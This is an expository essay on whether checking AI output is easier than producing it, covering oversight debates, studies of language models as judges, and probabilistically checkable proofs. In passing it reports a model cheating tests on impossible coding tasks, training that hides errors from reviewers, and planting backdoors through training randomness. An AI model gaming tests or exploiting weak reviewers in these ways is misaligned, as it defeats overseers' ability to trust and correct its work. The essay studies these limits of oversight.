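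Leike accepted that adversarial work may be much harder to evaluate. He pointed out that someone can plant a hidden backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers in its training, so a reviewer who doesn't know this could approve malicious training code. A similar problem can arise even when a model doesn't intend to deceive. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training a model to win human approval concentrates its remaining errors among the ones that reviewers are least likely to catch.

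Christiano argued that overseers can delegate work to AI without catching everything, as long as they have a meaningful chance of catching fraud. Wentworth had written that almost nobody would feel competent to review papers if missing an error carried a death sentence, and Christiano answered that nobody would feel competent to write them either. He also proposed using AI to look for flaws. Finding a security hole in a program may be extremely hard, but confirming a correct report of one is usually easy.

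Wentworth and Christiano also disagreed about the evidence. Wentworth said that people would mostly not know about flaws they couldn't recognise even after someone pointed them out, so the lack of known examples means little. Christiano replied that one can look for flaws that take 10 or 100 hours to confirm, and that an attacker can settle an argument about a software flaw by carrying out the attack. He had looked at results from a contest for writing innocent-looking malicious code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone explained them.

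Christiano seems right that confirming a reported flaw is much easier than finding it, at least in software. But his proposal only helps if some system finds the flaw and reports it. How often it must do so depends on whether people can recover from the flaws it misses. A company that loses money to fraud can tighten its controls and carry on, but a meaningful chance of detection is poor protection against a mistake that nobody can reverse.

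Wentworth returned to the disagreement in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024). He wrote that most of the goods in his house are probably bad in ways he didn't know to look for, and that he expects the same of alignment research delegated to AI. He still thought such delegation had a significant chance of success. A commenter had the opposite experience with popular products, mostly discovering good features he hadn't noticed. Even if Wentworth's fridge has flaws he missed, he was surely better off buying it than building one. Checking can be easier than producing and still be too hard to rely on, and an overseer who knows that checking is easier still doesn't know how many bad answers will get through.

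### Four tasks

The premises hold much better for some kinds of work than for others. A security audit has two rows in the table because it contains two kinds of claim.

| Task | Short certificate? | Cheap, accurate verifier? | Do we have it? | Does it check what we want? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solving a Sudoku | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Code change with tests | Yes | Yes, for passing the tests | Yes | Partly |
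| Audit: "here is a flaw" | Yes, a working attack | Yes | Usually | Yes |
| Audit: "no flaws remain" | Sometimes, for precisely stated properties | Only where such a proof exists | Sometimes | Partly |
| Long-range policy plan | None known | None known | No | No |

Solving a sudoku satisfies the premises only because the user wants nothing beyond a correct grid. A magazine editor who asks a model for a new puzzle wants it to have exactly one solution and to be enjoyable. A completed grid proves that the puzzle has at least one solution, and for ordinary 9-by-9 puzzles a program can quickly search for a second. But the editor needs human testers to find out whether the puzzle is enjoyable.

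Running tests on a code change takes little effort and shows definitively whether the change passes them. SWE-bench Verified uses such tests to grade AI systems on real problems from open-source projects. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared those grades with project maintainers' judgments. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 AI-written contributions. They would have rejected about half of the ones that passed, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. The contributions came from systems of mid-2024 to late 2025, which had no chance to revise their work after feedback. Current systems may well do better, but the tests still wouldn't measure everything a maintainer cares about.

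Tests can also reject good work. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that the tests in these projects can be too strict because their authors wrote them to check one specific change, so a different but equally good solution may fail.

A more serious problem is that a model can tamper with the check or look for a way around it. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7, when given coding tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default. The user also has to be willing to run the code. Leike suggested that if the code might contain something malicious, rewriting it from scratch could be easier than finding what is hidden in it.

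A model that reports a security flaw can supply an attack that exploits it, much as it can supply an input that triggers a reported bug. The user then tries the attack on an isolated copy of the software. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, Leike (2023) used bug reports as his main example of how one model could help people evaluate another's work, and noted that the helping model might not find every bug.

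The user of an audit usually also wants to know that no serious flaws remain. That claim, like the claim that a program has no bugs, covers every possible input, so a list of 12 confirmed flaws doesn't rule out a thirteenth. Wei wrote that any layperson can quickly check whether a website like Instagram works properly. A layperson can check that pages load and photographs post, but a site that does both can still expose its users' passwords.

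Suppose a government asks a model for a plan to keep its pension system solvent for 40 years. Officials can check the arithmetic, the cited statistics and whether the plan complies with existing law. They can't check whether the plan will work, because that depends on future birth rates, wages and elections. They also disagree about how much hardship for today's workers is acceptable. Waiting 40 years would reveal what happened under the plan but not what would have happened under a different one. Leike used economic policy as an example of something we may have no good system for evaluating.

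Describing such a plan as a very hard problem outside NP would be misleading, because more computing power would not help an overseer who doesn't know what to compute. Wentworth similarly describes choosing the fridge that best serves his long-term values as a problem outside NP, since he can't write a checking relation for it. A commenter replied that nobody has stated the choice of fridge as a computational problem, so complexity classes don't apply to it.

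Plans for making future AI systems safe resemble the pension plan, and they are what Leike and Christiano most wanted to delegate. Charlie Griffin's *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities* adds that the decisive test may be unsafe. To find out for certain whether a method controls a superintelligent system, somebody would have to build the system and see whether a catastrophe follows. Physicists corrected their mistaken belief in the luminiferous aether, a supposed medium for light waves, through experiments that endangered nobody. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment researchers can't rely on correcting their errors afterwards in this way.

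In January 2026 Leike, by then at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* that there had been little progress on hard tasks without clear criteria, despite much of a year's research. He remained optimistic, partly because researchers had found ways to measure progress in several areas of alignment, and partly because he expects people to understand the work of an automated researcher that is no better than they are. Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, is likewise most hopeful about research that people can evaluate by experiment or formal proof, and suggests using it to help automate the more conceptual work safely. Anthropic took a similar approach in August 2026, when it tested automated researchers on reducing failures such as deception, for which public benchmarks exist.

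For work of this kind, the case for oversight depends on how well the benchmarks and experiments represent what people want from future systems. The definition of NP doesn't help establish this. When people have no exact checker and must rely on their own judgment or a trained model's, whether judging is easier than producing is an empirical question, and the answer may vary by task.

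## Whether language models check answers better than they produce them

Researchers have tested many language models both as provers and as learned judges. Sufficiently capable models usually gain something from checking on mathematics, logic puzzles and programming tasks. The gain is often close to zero for trivia questions and for recent models that check their own work, and it can be negative for weak models or unfamiliar puzzles.

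Complexity theory doesn't predict this pattern. It compares the best algorithm for finding a certificate with a fast algorithm for checking one, and a model acting as a judge may run neither. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for each, whether the token belongs to a 3-colouring or to a verdict on one. A model that reasons in writing may also write about as much before a verdict as before an answer. It could compare the colours at both ends of every edge, but it may skip edges or misread the graph. Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, argued that a problem's complexity should be largely irrelevant to a model that mostly retrieves text resembling its training data.

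### Measuring the gap

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement from using a verifier to filter a prover's answers:

gap(f, g) = J(f[w(û_g)]) − J(f)

f is the prover and g is the verifier. J(f) is the average quality of the prover's answers. For questions with definite answers, this is the fraction that are correct. The verifier gives each answer a score û_g, and w turns that score into a weight, such as 1 for an accepted answer and 0 for a rejected one. With those weights, the first term is the average quality of the accepted answers. When f and g are the same model, the gap measures what the model gains by checking its own work.

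Suppose a model answers a question ten times and gets four right. It then judges all ten answers, accepting three of the right ones and two of the wrong ones. Three of the five accepted answers are right, so accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, a gap of 20 percentage points. Song and colleagues also use a relative gap, which divides this gain by the largest possible gain. Here that is 20 points out of 60, or one third.

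For a single question that the prover sometimes gets right and sometimes wrong, this gap is positive whenever the verifier accepts right answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, as in the example, where the rates are 75% and 33%. So a positive gap means only that the verdicts contain some information about which answers are right. The verifier may still accept a large share of the wrong ones.

Other researchers compare how often a model's verdicts are right with how often its answers are. The model in the example gives the right verdict seven times out of ten and the right answer four times out of ten, but a judge that rejected every answer would give the right verdict six times out of ten. Many studies therefore report balanced accuracy, the average of the rate at which a judge accepts right answers and the rate at which it rejects wrong ones. The model scores 71% on this measure, and a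 judge that rejects everything scores 50%.

### Early tests on puzzles

Stechly and colleagues tested GPT-4 on 100 instances each of four kinds of puzzle. In graph colouring, the model had to colour a small graph with a given number of colours. In Game of 24, it had to combine four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In Blocksworld, it had to find a series of legal moves that restacks some blocks. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with unrelated words in place of the usual names for moves and conditions.

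GPT-4 proposed a solution and then judged it in response to a separate prompt. If it approved the solution, the process stopped. Otherwise, its criticism was added to the next prompt, and the process repeated for up to 15 rounds. The researchers then replaced GPT-4's verdicts with those of an exact checker. In the last version, they also removed the feedback and repeated the original question until the checker accepted an answer or GPT-4 had made 15 attempts.

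| Puzzles solved | One attempt | Self-critique | Exact checker, yes/no feedback | Exact checker, no feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 40% |
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 28% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 9% |

The fall in Game of 24 is only two puzzles, but the fall in graph colouring is large. In a separate test on 500 proposed colourings, GPT-4 rejected 113 of the 118 correct ones and accepted 25 of the 382 incorrect ones. Keeping only the colourings it accepted would have left 5 correct out of 30 (17%), compared with 118 out of 500 (24%) in the full set, so the gap was negative. Its verdicts were right 72% of the time, while rejecting every colouring would have been right 76% of the time.

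Self-critique helped on only one puzzle, Blocksworld. Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with different names, so the same checking procedure works for both. Yet GPT-4 rejected 15% of correct plans in Blocksworld and 97% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is strong evidence that it wasn't following that procedure.

Later models do much better than GPT-4 on puzzles like these, but Song and colleagues found a similar mismatch with theory in other models of its time. They gave 288 four-by-four Sudokus to Qwen-2, a family of open models from Alibaba. Models with up to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) gained essentially nothing from checking their own grids, although checking such a grid takes only a few steps. The 72-billion-parameter model solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and using its checks to filter its answers raised this by 17 points, to about 26%. On a set of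 trivia questions, no Qwen-2 model gained as much as one point. Song and colleagues suggested that checking adds little there because a model either has learned the relevant fact or hasn't.

### Harder problems, stronger provers and better judges

Most of these tests had a model judge its own answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, varied the answering model and the judging model separately. They used 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems from 12 benchmarks. GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion parameters answered each problem 64 times. Every model then judged a sample of every model's answers without seeing the correct answer. The researchers rated each problem's difficulty by how often the models solved it.

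Judges rejected more correct solutions as problems got harder, but their success at catching wrong ones showed no consistent trend. Case studies suggest that judges often check a solution by first solving the problem themselves and then comparing the results, so on a hard problem they may reject a correct answer because it differs from their own wrong one.

The prover's strength mainly affected how judges handled wrong answers. Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions from Llama-3.1-8B, a fairly weak model, but only 17% of those from the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Zhou and colleagues made this comparison on problems that every model got wrong at least once, so the gap isn't only due to strong models failing on harder problems. In the cases they examined, weak models contradicted themselves, while strong models made an early mistake and reasoned consistently from it. This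 weakens the case that weak overseers can supervise strong models, because judges most often miss the errors that strong models make.

Models that were better at solving problems were generally better judges, but how much better depended on the problem. On problems of medium difficulty, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the judge's problem-solving ability. On hard mathematics problems it levelled off at around 65%, and on hard reasoning problems it was below the 50% expected from random guessing.

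Zhou and colleagues also used the judges as filters. On one set of fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering with GPT-4o's verdicts cut Google's Gemma2-27B's lead over the smaller Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5. When the prover was strong, GPT-4o offered little advantage over a 7-billion-parameter judge, because neither improved the results much.

How much a judge helps also depends on how similar it is to the prover. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, tested 37 models on nine tasks, including 3-SAT, Sudoku and matrix multiplication. Models gained least from judging their own answers and most from a judge in a different model family. Models that were better at solving problems were more likely to approve wrong answers when these came from themselves or a closely related model. The gains were largest on mathematical and logical tasks.

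Lu and colleagues suspected that newer models gain little from a second check because they already check their work while answering. They searched for phrases such as "let me check" and found them in 96% of answers from Qwen3 and 73% from DeepSeek's reasoning models, but in only 1–2% from the older Llama 3 and Qwen2.5. Such phrases are a crude sign of checking. Still, a model that gains almost nothing from a second check isn't necessarily bad at checking, since it may have used the same skill while answering.

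### Grading mathematical proofs

A proof written in ordinary language has no exact checker unless somebody translates it into a formal language such as Lean. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked ten models to prove 245 undergraduate and doctoral-level theorems and to judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had already marked. A specially trained judge graded the new proofs. The table shows five of the models, and its last column is calculated from the two before it.

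| Model | Undergraduate theorems proved | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Valid share of accepted proofs, if half of all proofs are valid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (highest effort) | 64.5% | 78.9% | 73.3% | 75% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 59.0% | 96.4% | 37.9% | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 54.0% | 78.1% | 70.6% | 73% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.5% | 94.0% | 49.0% | 65% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 20.5% | 95.2% | 38.7% | 61% |

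Filtering a mixed set of proofs with any judge in the table would improve it, so the gap is positive. gpt-oss-120b proved about a third as many theorems as Claude Opus 4.8 but was just as useful a filter. Kong and colleagues compared the two skills directly on 31 doctoral-level problems. Success at writing proofs correlated only weakly with overall success at judging them, with a rank correlation of 0.21 (1 would mean that both skills rank the models in the same order). Success at writing proofs correlated strongly with rejecting invalid proofs (0.78) and negatively with accepting valid ones (−0.49).

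GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, nearly always because it treated harmless omissions as serious errors. It also accepted 112 invalid ones. About 88% of these contained faulty reasoning or were structurally incomplete, although such errors caused only 30% of its own failures as a prover. So a model that can avoid a kind of error may still miss it in somebody else's proof. GPT-5.5 also sometimes rejected an invalid proof for the wrong reason. When Kong and colleagues required a correct explanation as well as a correct verdict, its success on invalid proofs fell from 73% to 55%.

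Models would probably do better on typical proofs, because the benchmark's proofs were chosen for looking plausible and for drawing conflicting verdicts from an automatic judge. Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) used olympiad problems in *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* and found average balanced accuracies from 77% for Qwen3.5-35B to 88% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The instructions mattered as much as the choice of model. A prompt that required strict step-by-step checking made judges reject many correct proofs and lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27.3%.

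Naik and colleagues noticed two common ways for a judge to miss an error. It might repeat the proof's faulty step and approve it, or fill a gap in the argument without reporting it. They then used an AI coding agent to search for prompts that would help gpt-oss-120b find the errors in 140 flawed proofs. Using a set of 12 prompts, the model found the errors in nearly all of the proofs, compared with 108 using the strictest single prompt. Some of these prompts also led it to reject more than a third of correct proofs. A second search produced a panel of 12 judgments that accepts a proof if at least eight approve. On one dataset, the panel raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%. The smaller models could evidently recognise many errors that they missed when given a general instruction to grade the proof.

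Judges also do better with a reference solution. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) planted errors in solutions to six olympiad problems and had experts grade the 48 proofs from 0 to 7. They measured agreement on a scale where 1 is perfect, 0 is chance, and large disagreements count more than small ones. Two experts agreed at 0.76. All fourteen models scored below 0.70 with a correct solution and a marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) reports that even cheap open models can match Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at pass-or-fail grading when they have a reference proof and a rubric. A reference lets a judge compare two arguments, but someone who asks a model to prove a new theorem has none to supply.

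### Stories, facts and unsolved questions

Some tasks, such as writing a short story, have no correct answer. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had two small models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, write several stories for each prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 preferred the chosen stories to single attempts more than half the time, even when there were only two to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories and was larger for Qwen3-8B. Because GPT-5.2 was the judge, this shows that the small models' preferences partly match a bigger model's, which may differ from readers'. After Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B using its own comparisons, people preferred its stories to the original model's 70.5% of the time.

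Other questions have answers that nobody knows. For *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange and wanted to use language models as judges to screen models' answers. They tested the judges on Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of questions with known answers. As models became more capable, their accuracy at judging rose faster than their accuracy at answering. But models got most of that exam wrong at the time, so a judge could score well by rejecting nearly everything. Nie and colleagues warn that their judges are often wrong, and use them only to weed out bad answers before people review the rest.

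Language models clearly check answers better than they produce them on practical computing tasks. *Blind Spots* (2026) tested models that had to choose the best of 32 attempts at command-line tasks. On two benchmarks, the large open model GLM-5.2 recovered 53% and 65% of the difference between choosing at random and always choosing a successful attempt when there was one. Small models recovered 28–31% and 41–45%.

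How much better a model recognises a fact than states it depends on how often the fact appeared in training. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models could recognise a fact before they could state it, and further training usually closed the gap. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash showed the same pattern with real share prices, basketball scores and lottery numbers. They could neither recognise nor state the most obscure facts, could only recognise somewhat better-known ones, and could do both for the best-known.

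This doesn't necessarily contradict the near-zero gap that Song and colleagues found for trivia. Davidson and colleagues had models judge answers that somebody else supplied, while Song and colleagues had them judge their own, which models are likely to rate as plausible even when wrong. Davidson and colleagues also found a case where models answered better than they judged. After training on an updated version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but accepted both the old and new answers as correct.

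In all these tests, the judge was given a particular answer. Writing a check that works for any answer is a different task, and *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models' advantage at judging doesn't carry over to it. When models list the acceptable answers to a question, they leave some out. *VerifierBench* (2026) tested 36 configurations of AI agents, some using GPT-6 Astra, on writing programs that check solutions. In every configuration, the programs were worse at accepting valid solutions than at rejecting invalid ones. Most of the wrongful rejections analysed came from programs that rejected every solution to their task. Such a program never accepts a wrong answer, so its fault shows up only when it is tested on an answer known to be right.

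## Probabilistically checkable proofs and why ordinary text is not one

Long answers are hard to check by sampling, even for a reviewer who never misjudges a step. Suppose a language model supports its conclusion with an argument of 1,000 steps, exactly one of which is false. A reviewer who checks 20 randomly chosen steps has a 2% chance of finding the false one. For a 95% chance, the reviewer has to check 950 steps.

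The PCP theorem, proved in 1992, shows that a prover can rewrite a proof so that a verifier who reads a fixed number of randomly chosen bits, however long the proof is, will probably reject it if the claim is false. The check depends on this rewriting, and nobody knows how to do it to an argument in ordinary prose.

### What the theorem states

A probabilistically checkable proof, or PCP, is a string of bits in which the verifier can look up any position without reading the others. Arora and Barak, in *Computational Complexity*, a textbook that shares its name with Fortnow and Gasarch's blog, describe the verifier by two numbers, which may depend on the length n of the claim:

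- **r** is the number of coins the verifier tosses.
- **q** is the number of bits it reads from the proof.

The verifier runs in polynomial time and, as in Goldreich's definition of an interactive proof, has c = 1 and s = 1/2. PCP[r, q] is the class of decision problems that have such a verifier, ignoring constant factors in r and q. The PCP theorem is the equation

NP = PCP[log n, 1]

where the 1 means that q is a constant.

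The number of coin flips, r, limits the length of the proof. The flips have 2^r possible outcomes, and the verifier reads q positions for each, so across all outcomes it can read at most q × 2^r positions. This limit is polynomial in n if r is proportional to log n, but if r is polynomial in n, the proof may be exponentially long.

Goldreich's protocol for showing that two graphs are different becomes an exponentially long PCP if the prover writes down all its answers in advance. The proof has one bit for every possible graph on the given vertices, and that bit records which of the two originals the graph is a renamed copy of. The verifier shuffles one of the originals as before and looks up only the bit for the resulting graph. With five vertices the proof has 2^10 = 1,024 bits, and with 100 vertices it has 2^4950.

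| Coins (r) | Bits read (q) | Problems the verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| None | log n | P |
| None | Polynomial | NP, by reading an ordinary certificate |
| log n | Constant | NP |
| Polynomial | Constant | NEXP |

NEXP is defined like NP, except that certificates may be exponentially long and the checker may take exponential time. Goldwasser points out in *On the Work of Madhu Sudan* that NEXP is provably larger than NP. So a polynomial-time verifier that tosses coins and reads parts of a very long proof can check some claims that no ordinary certificate could establish.

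Before 1992, the number of bits read always grew with the length of the claim, and Goldwasser recalls that this seemed unavoidable. Sanjeev Arora and Shmuel Safra reduced it to about √(log n) for a claim of length n. Arora, Carsten Lund, Rajeev Motwani, Madhu Sudan and Mario Szegedy then made it constant.

The theorem limits only how much of the proof the verifier reads. The verifier still has to read the whole claim, and the prover has to commit to the proof before the verifier makes its random choices, as with the matrix C in Freivalds's test.

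### Why a record of the work is not enough

Sampling cannot reliably check a computer's record of its own calculation, even though the record consists of small steps that anyone can check separately. Christos Papadimitriou and Mihalis Yannakakis explained in 1988, in a passage that Arora and Barak quote, that this is because computation is "an inherently unstable, non-robust mathematical object".

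Suppose a program examines a claim and correctly prints "false" after a million steps. A dishonest prover can copy the record of the computation and change the last line to "true". Only that step is wrong, so a verifier that checks one random step will nearly always miss it. Cook's 1971 translation of computations into 3-SAT has the same weakness. It can turn a false claim into a formula where no assignment satisfies every clause but some assignment satisfies almost all of them, so a verifier that tests one random clause will nearly always accept.

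### Spreading one error over half the proof

The easiest PCP to follow has exponentially long proofs. Arora and Barak set it out for systems of equations in arithmetic modulo 2, where every number is 0 or 1 and 1 + 1 = 0. Deciding whether a system has a solution is NP-complete if its equations can multiply two variables together. A prover can turn a computation into such a system by giving each intermediate bit a variable and each operation an equation. For example, "c is a AND b" becomes c + ab = 0.

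Here is a tiny system:

1. xy + xz = 1
2. xy + yz = 0
3. yz + z = 1

Its only solution is x = 1, y = 0, z = 1, or 101 for short. An ordinary certificate would consist of those three bits. The prover instead writes down the sum, modulo 2, of every selection of them. Position 011 leaves out x and includes y and z, so its entry is 0 + 1 = 1. This encoding is called the Hadamard code. The table below shows the code for 101 and for the wrong assignment 111.

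| Position | 000 | 001 | 010 | 011 | 100 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code for 101 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Code for 111 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The two assignments differ in one bit, but their codes differ in the four of eight positions that include y. The codes of any two different assignments, even to a million variables, differ in exactly half of all positions. This is because, if the assignments differ on a variable, adding that variable to a selection or removing it always changes whether the two sums agree.

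Besides the first table, which we call f, the prover writes a longer table, g, which encodes the nine products of two variables in the same way. With the solution 101, the products x·x, x·z, z·x and z·z are 1 and the other five are 0. The table g contains the sum of every selection of these nine products, so it has 2^9 = 512 entries. One entry is xy + xz, the left side of equation 1. Another is yz + z·z, which equals yz + z, the left side of equation 3, because z·z always equals z. The table also has an entry for the left side of any sum of the equations.

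Goldwasser compares this rewriting to encoding a message so that it survives noise, with a dishonest prover in place of the noise. Decoding a message normally requires reading all of it, but the verifier needs to read only a few bits because it is confirming that the prover has encoded a valid certificate, not recovering the certificate.

### Checking the encoded proof

The verifier first tests whether each table is close to a Hadamard code. In a Hadamard code, if one position is the sum of two others, its entry is the sum of theirs. For example, 011 and 110 add up digit by digit to 101, and their entries, 1 and 1, add up to the entry at 101, which is 0. Mathematicians call a table with this property linear, and the linear tables are exactly the Hadamard codes. In 1990, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld devised a test that picks two random positions, reads their entries and the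 entry at their sum, and rejects if the first two entries don't add up to the third.

Suppose the prover changes the entry at 101 from 0 to 1. Of the 64 ways to pick the two positions, 18 (28%) expose the change. *Notes on Complexity Theory* gives a general guarantee that if a table differs from every linear table in at least a fraction ε of its positions, the test rejects it with probability at least ε. Here ε is 1/8.

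The linearity test shows only that a table is probably close to linear, because a very long table with a single wrong entry will nearly always pass. If more than one entry in 1,000 must change to make a table linear, repeating the test 693 times will reject it at least half the time.

A dishonest prover might put its few wrong entries where the verifier will look up the equations, so the verifier uses a method called local correction, which never relies on a single entry. To find the entry that belongs at 101, it picks a random position s and adds the entries at s and s + 101. In the altered table, reading position 101 directly always gives the wrong answer, but local correction gives the right one for six of the eight choices of s. If at most one entry in 1,000 is wrong, local correction works at least 99.8% of the time for every position, because each of the two positions it reads, taken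 alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the table.

Next, the verifier checks that g encodes the products of the variables in f. Without this check, a prover could cheat by treating the products as unrelated numbers. For example, if the right side of equation 2 were 1 instead of 0, the system would have no solution. A prover could still set xz and yz to 1 and every other product to 0. These values satisfy all three equations, and the table that encodes them is linear. But no assignment to the variables produces these values, because xz can be 1 only if z is 1, and the prover has set z·z to 0.

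To catch this, the verifier picks two random selections of variables, multiplies their entries in f, and compares the result with the corresponding entry in g. In the honest proof, for example, x is 1 and y + z is 1, so the entry for xy + xz should be 1, and it is. If g encodes anything other than the right products, each trial detects the error with probability at least 1/4, so ten trials all miss it at most 5.6% of the time. The check is stronger with a larger range of numbers. According to *the PCP Theorem in Lean*, one trial in arithmetic modulo a prime p misses the error with probability at most (2p − 1)/p², which is 3/4 when p = 2 and less than 2% when p = 101.

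Finally, the verifier tosses a coin for each equation, adds up the equations whose coins land heads, and tests the sum. If only equations 1 and 3 are chosen, the sum is xy + xz + yz + z = 0, and the verifier needs only one entry of g to test it. Testing one random equation instead would bring back the original problem, since the assignment might violate only one equation out of 1,000 and the verifier would probably miss it.

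With the altered equation 2, an honest encoding of 101 violates only that equation, and four of the eight selections include it. When an assignment violates several equations, two errors in the same selection cancel, but exactly half of the selections still give a false sum. So one lookup detects a single false equation half the time, whether there are 1,000 equations or a million. A failed sum does not show which equation is false, though, whereas a reviewer who spots a false step knows where it is.

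If the system has no solution, these checks will probably catch a prover who claims it has one. Tables far from any codeword are likely to fail the linearity test. Tables close to a codeword determine a specific assignment, and then either g doesn't match that assignment or the assignment violates an equation.

Arora and Barak put an upper bound of 0.8 on the chance that a false claim passes every check in one run, so four runs lower the bound to 0.41. With the repetitions given here, including the extra reads for local correction, four runs read about 17,000 bits. That is far more than the 520 bits in the whole proof for three variables, but the number of bits read would be no higher for a million variables. The obstacle is the length of the proof, which is 2^n + 2^(n²) bits for n variables. Five variables need 33,554,464 bits, and 100 variables need more than 10^3010.

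### Getting the proof down to polynomial length

The full theorem keeps the number of reads constant and makes the proof only polynomially long. The theorem's original proof used additional codes based on polynomials. Practical PCP systems also use a polynomial-based code, the Reed–Solomon code (Quanta Magazine, 2022).

Dinur (2005), in *The PCP Theorem by Gap Amplification*, found a different route, which starts from a problem such as 3-colouring. If a graph with n edges has no 3-colouring, every attempt breaks the rule on at least one edge, but perhaps on only one. A verifier that checks a random edge may then catch the error with probability only 1/n. Each round of Dinur's construction produces a new system of constraints in which the smallest possible fraction of broken ones is about twice as large, until it reaches a fixed constant. If the original graph has a 3-colouring, every new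 system still has a perfect solution. A round consists of three operations:

1. **Preprocessing** splits each vertex into several copies and adds constraints that require the copies to agree. It also adds connections so that no part of the graph is isolated from the rest.
2. **Powering** replaces the colour at each vertex with a longer symbol, which records that colour and the colours of all vertices up to t/2 steps away. A new constraint joins the two ends of each path of t steps. It requires their symbols to agree and to satisfy the old constraints nearby.
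3. **Composition** replaces each constraint on these long symbols with a small PCP that uses short symbols again.

Powering increases the fraction of broken constraints by a factor of roughly √t. Many symbols now record the colour of each vertex, so a prover can no longer confine an error to one place. The other two operations reverse some of this increase, but a large enough fixed t compensates. Each constraint has a constant size in composition, so the prover can use even the inefficient Hadamard construction.

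Going from 1/n to a constant takes about log₂ n rounds. If each round multiplies the system's size by at most a constant C, the total growth is at most a factor of C^(log₂ n) = n^(log₂ C), which is polynomial in n. Dinur also combined her method with an earlier construction to get proofs that are longer than the original problem by a factor of only a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

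### The same theorem as a statement about approximation

MAX-3SAT is the problem of satisfying as many clauses of a 3-SAT formula as possible. The PCP theorem is equivalent to the statement that, for some constant ρ below 1, it is NP-hard to distinguish 3-SAT formulas in which some assignment satisfies every clause from those in which every assignment satisfies less than a fraction ρ of the clauses. NP-hard means at least as hard as every problem in NP.

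To get from a PCP to this statement, we list the test that the verifier performs for each outcome of its coin flips. There are polynomially many tests, and each depends on q bits of the proof. The fraction of tests that a proof passes is the probability that the verifier accepts it. Rewriting each test as clauses with at most three conditions gives a 3-SAT formula with the required gap. To get from the statement to a PCP, we use an assignment to the formula's variables as the proof, and the verifier picks a random clause and reads the bits that the clause depends on.

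If each clause involves three different variables, random values satisfy 7/8 of the clauses on average, because only one of the eight settings of a clause's variables violates it. Johan Håstad later proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a fraction that exceeds 7/8 by any fixed amount. Goldwasser notes that this holds even when some assignment satisfies every clause.

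So a verifier that reads three bits can have c = 1 and s barely above 7/8. Repeating the check 35 times on one of Håstad's proofs, which takes 105 bits in total, brings the error below 1% however long the proof is.

The unique games conjecture, which Subhash Khot proposed in 2002 and OpenAI proved in October 2026, concerns checks that read only two symbols. In a unique game, as *Optimal Algorithms and Hardness for Max-Cut in Bounded Degree Graphs* (2026) defines it, each possible value of one symbol leaves exactly one acceptable value for the other. If some proof passes every check, it is easy to find, because one can guess one symbol and work out the rest from it. The theorem shows that the problem becomes hard when a few checks are allowed to fail. For any ε and δ between 0 and 1/2, every problem in NP has proofs in some fixed alphabet that a verifier can check this way, with c = 1 − ε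 and s = δ. The alphabet in OpenAI's construction is enormous, according to *What the Machine Invented*. The accompanying Lean development also proves the PCP theorem from scratch. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, explains that for many optimisation problems, doing even slightly better than a standard approximation method, semidefinite programming, is now known to be NP-hard. But Fortnow (2026), in *Open No More*, noted that none of the results OpenAI released that day brought P versus NP closer to a solution.

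### What a language model would have to write

To use a PCP, a language model would have to re-encode its whole argument, which it could do only if the argument were a formally specified computation. The equations in the Hadamard construction come from the checking relation R, so somebody has to write down R before the prover can encode anything.

Formal mathematics meets this condition. Arora and Barak point out that if a program can check proofs in some formal system in polynomial time, then deciding whether a statement has a proof of at most n symbols is a problem in NP. A model that has found a formal proof can therefore convert it into a PCP mechanically, in polynomial time. In practice a computer can usually check the whole formal proof, so a PCP is useful mainly to a verifier that lacks the resources to read it all.

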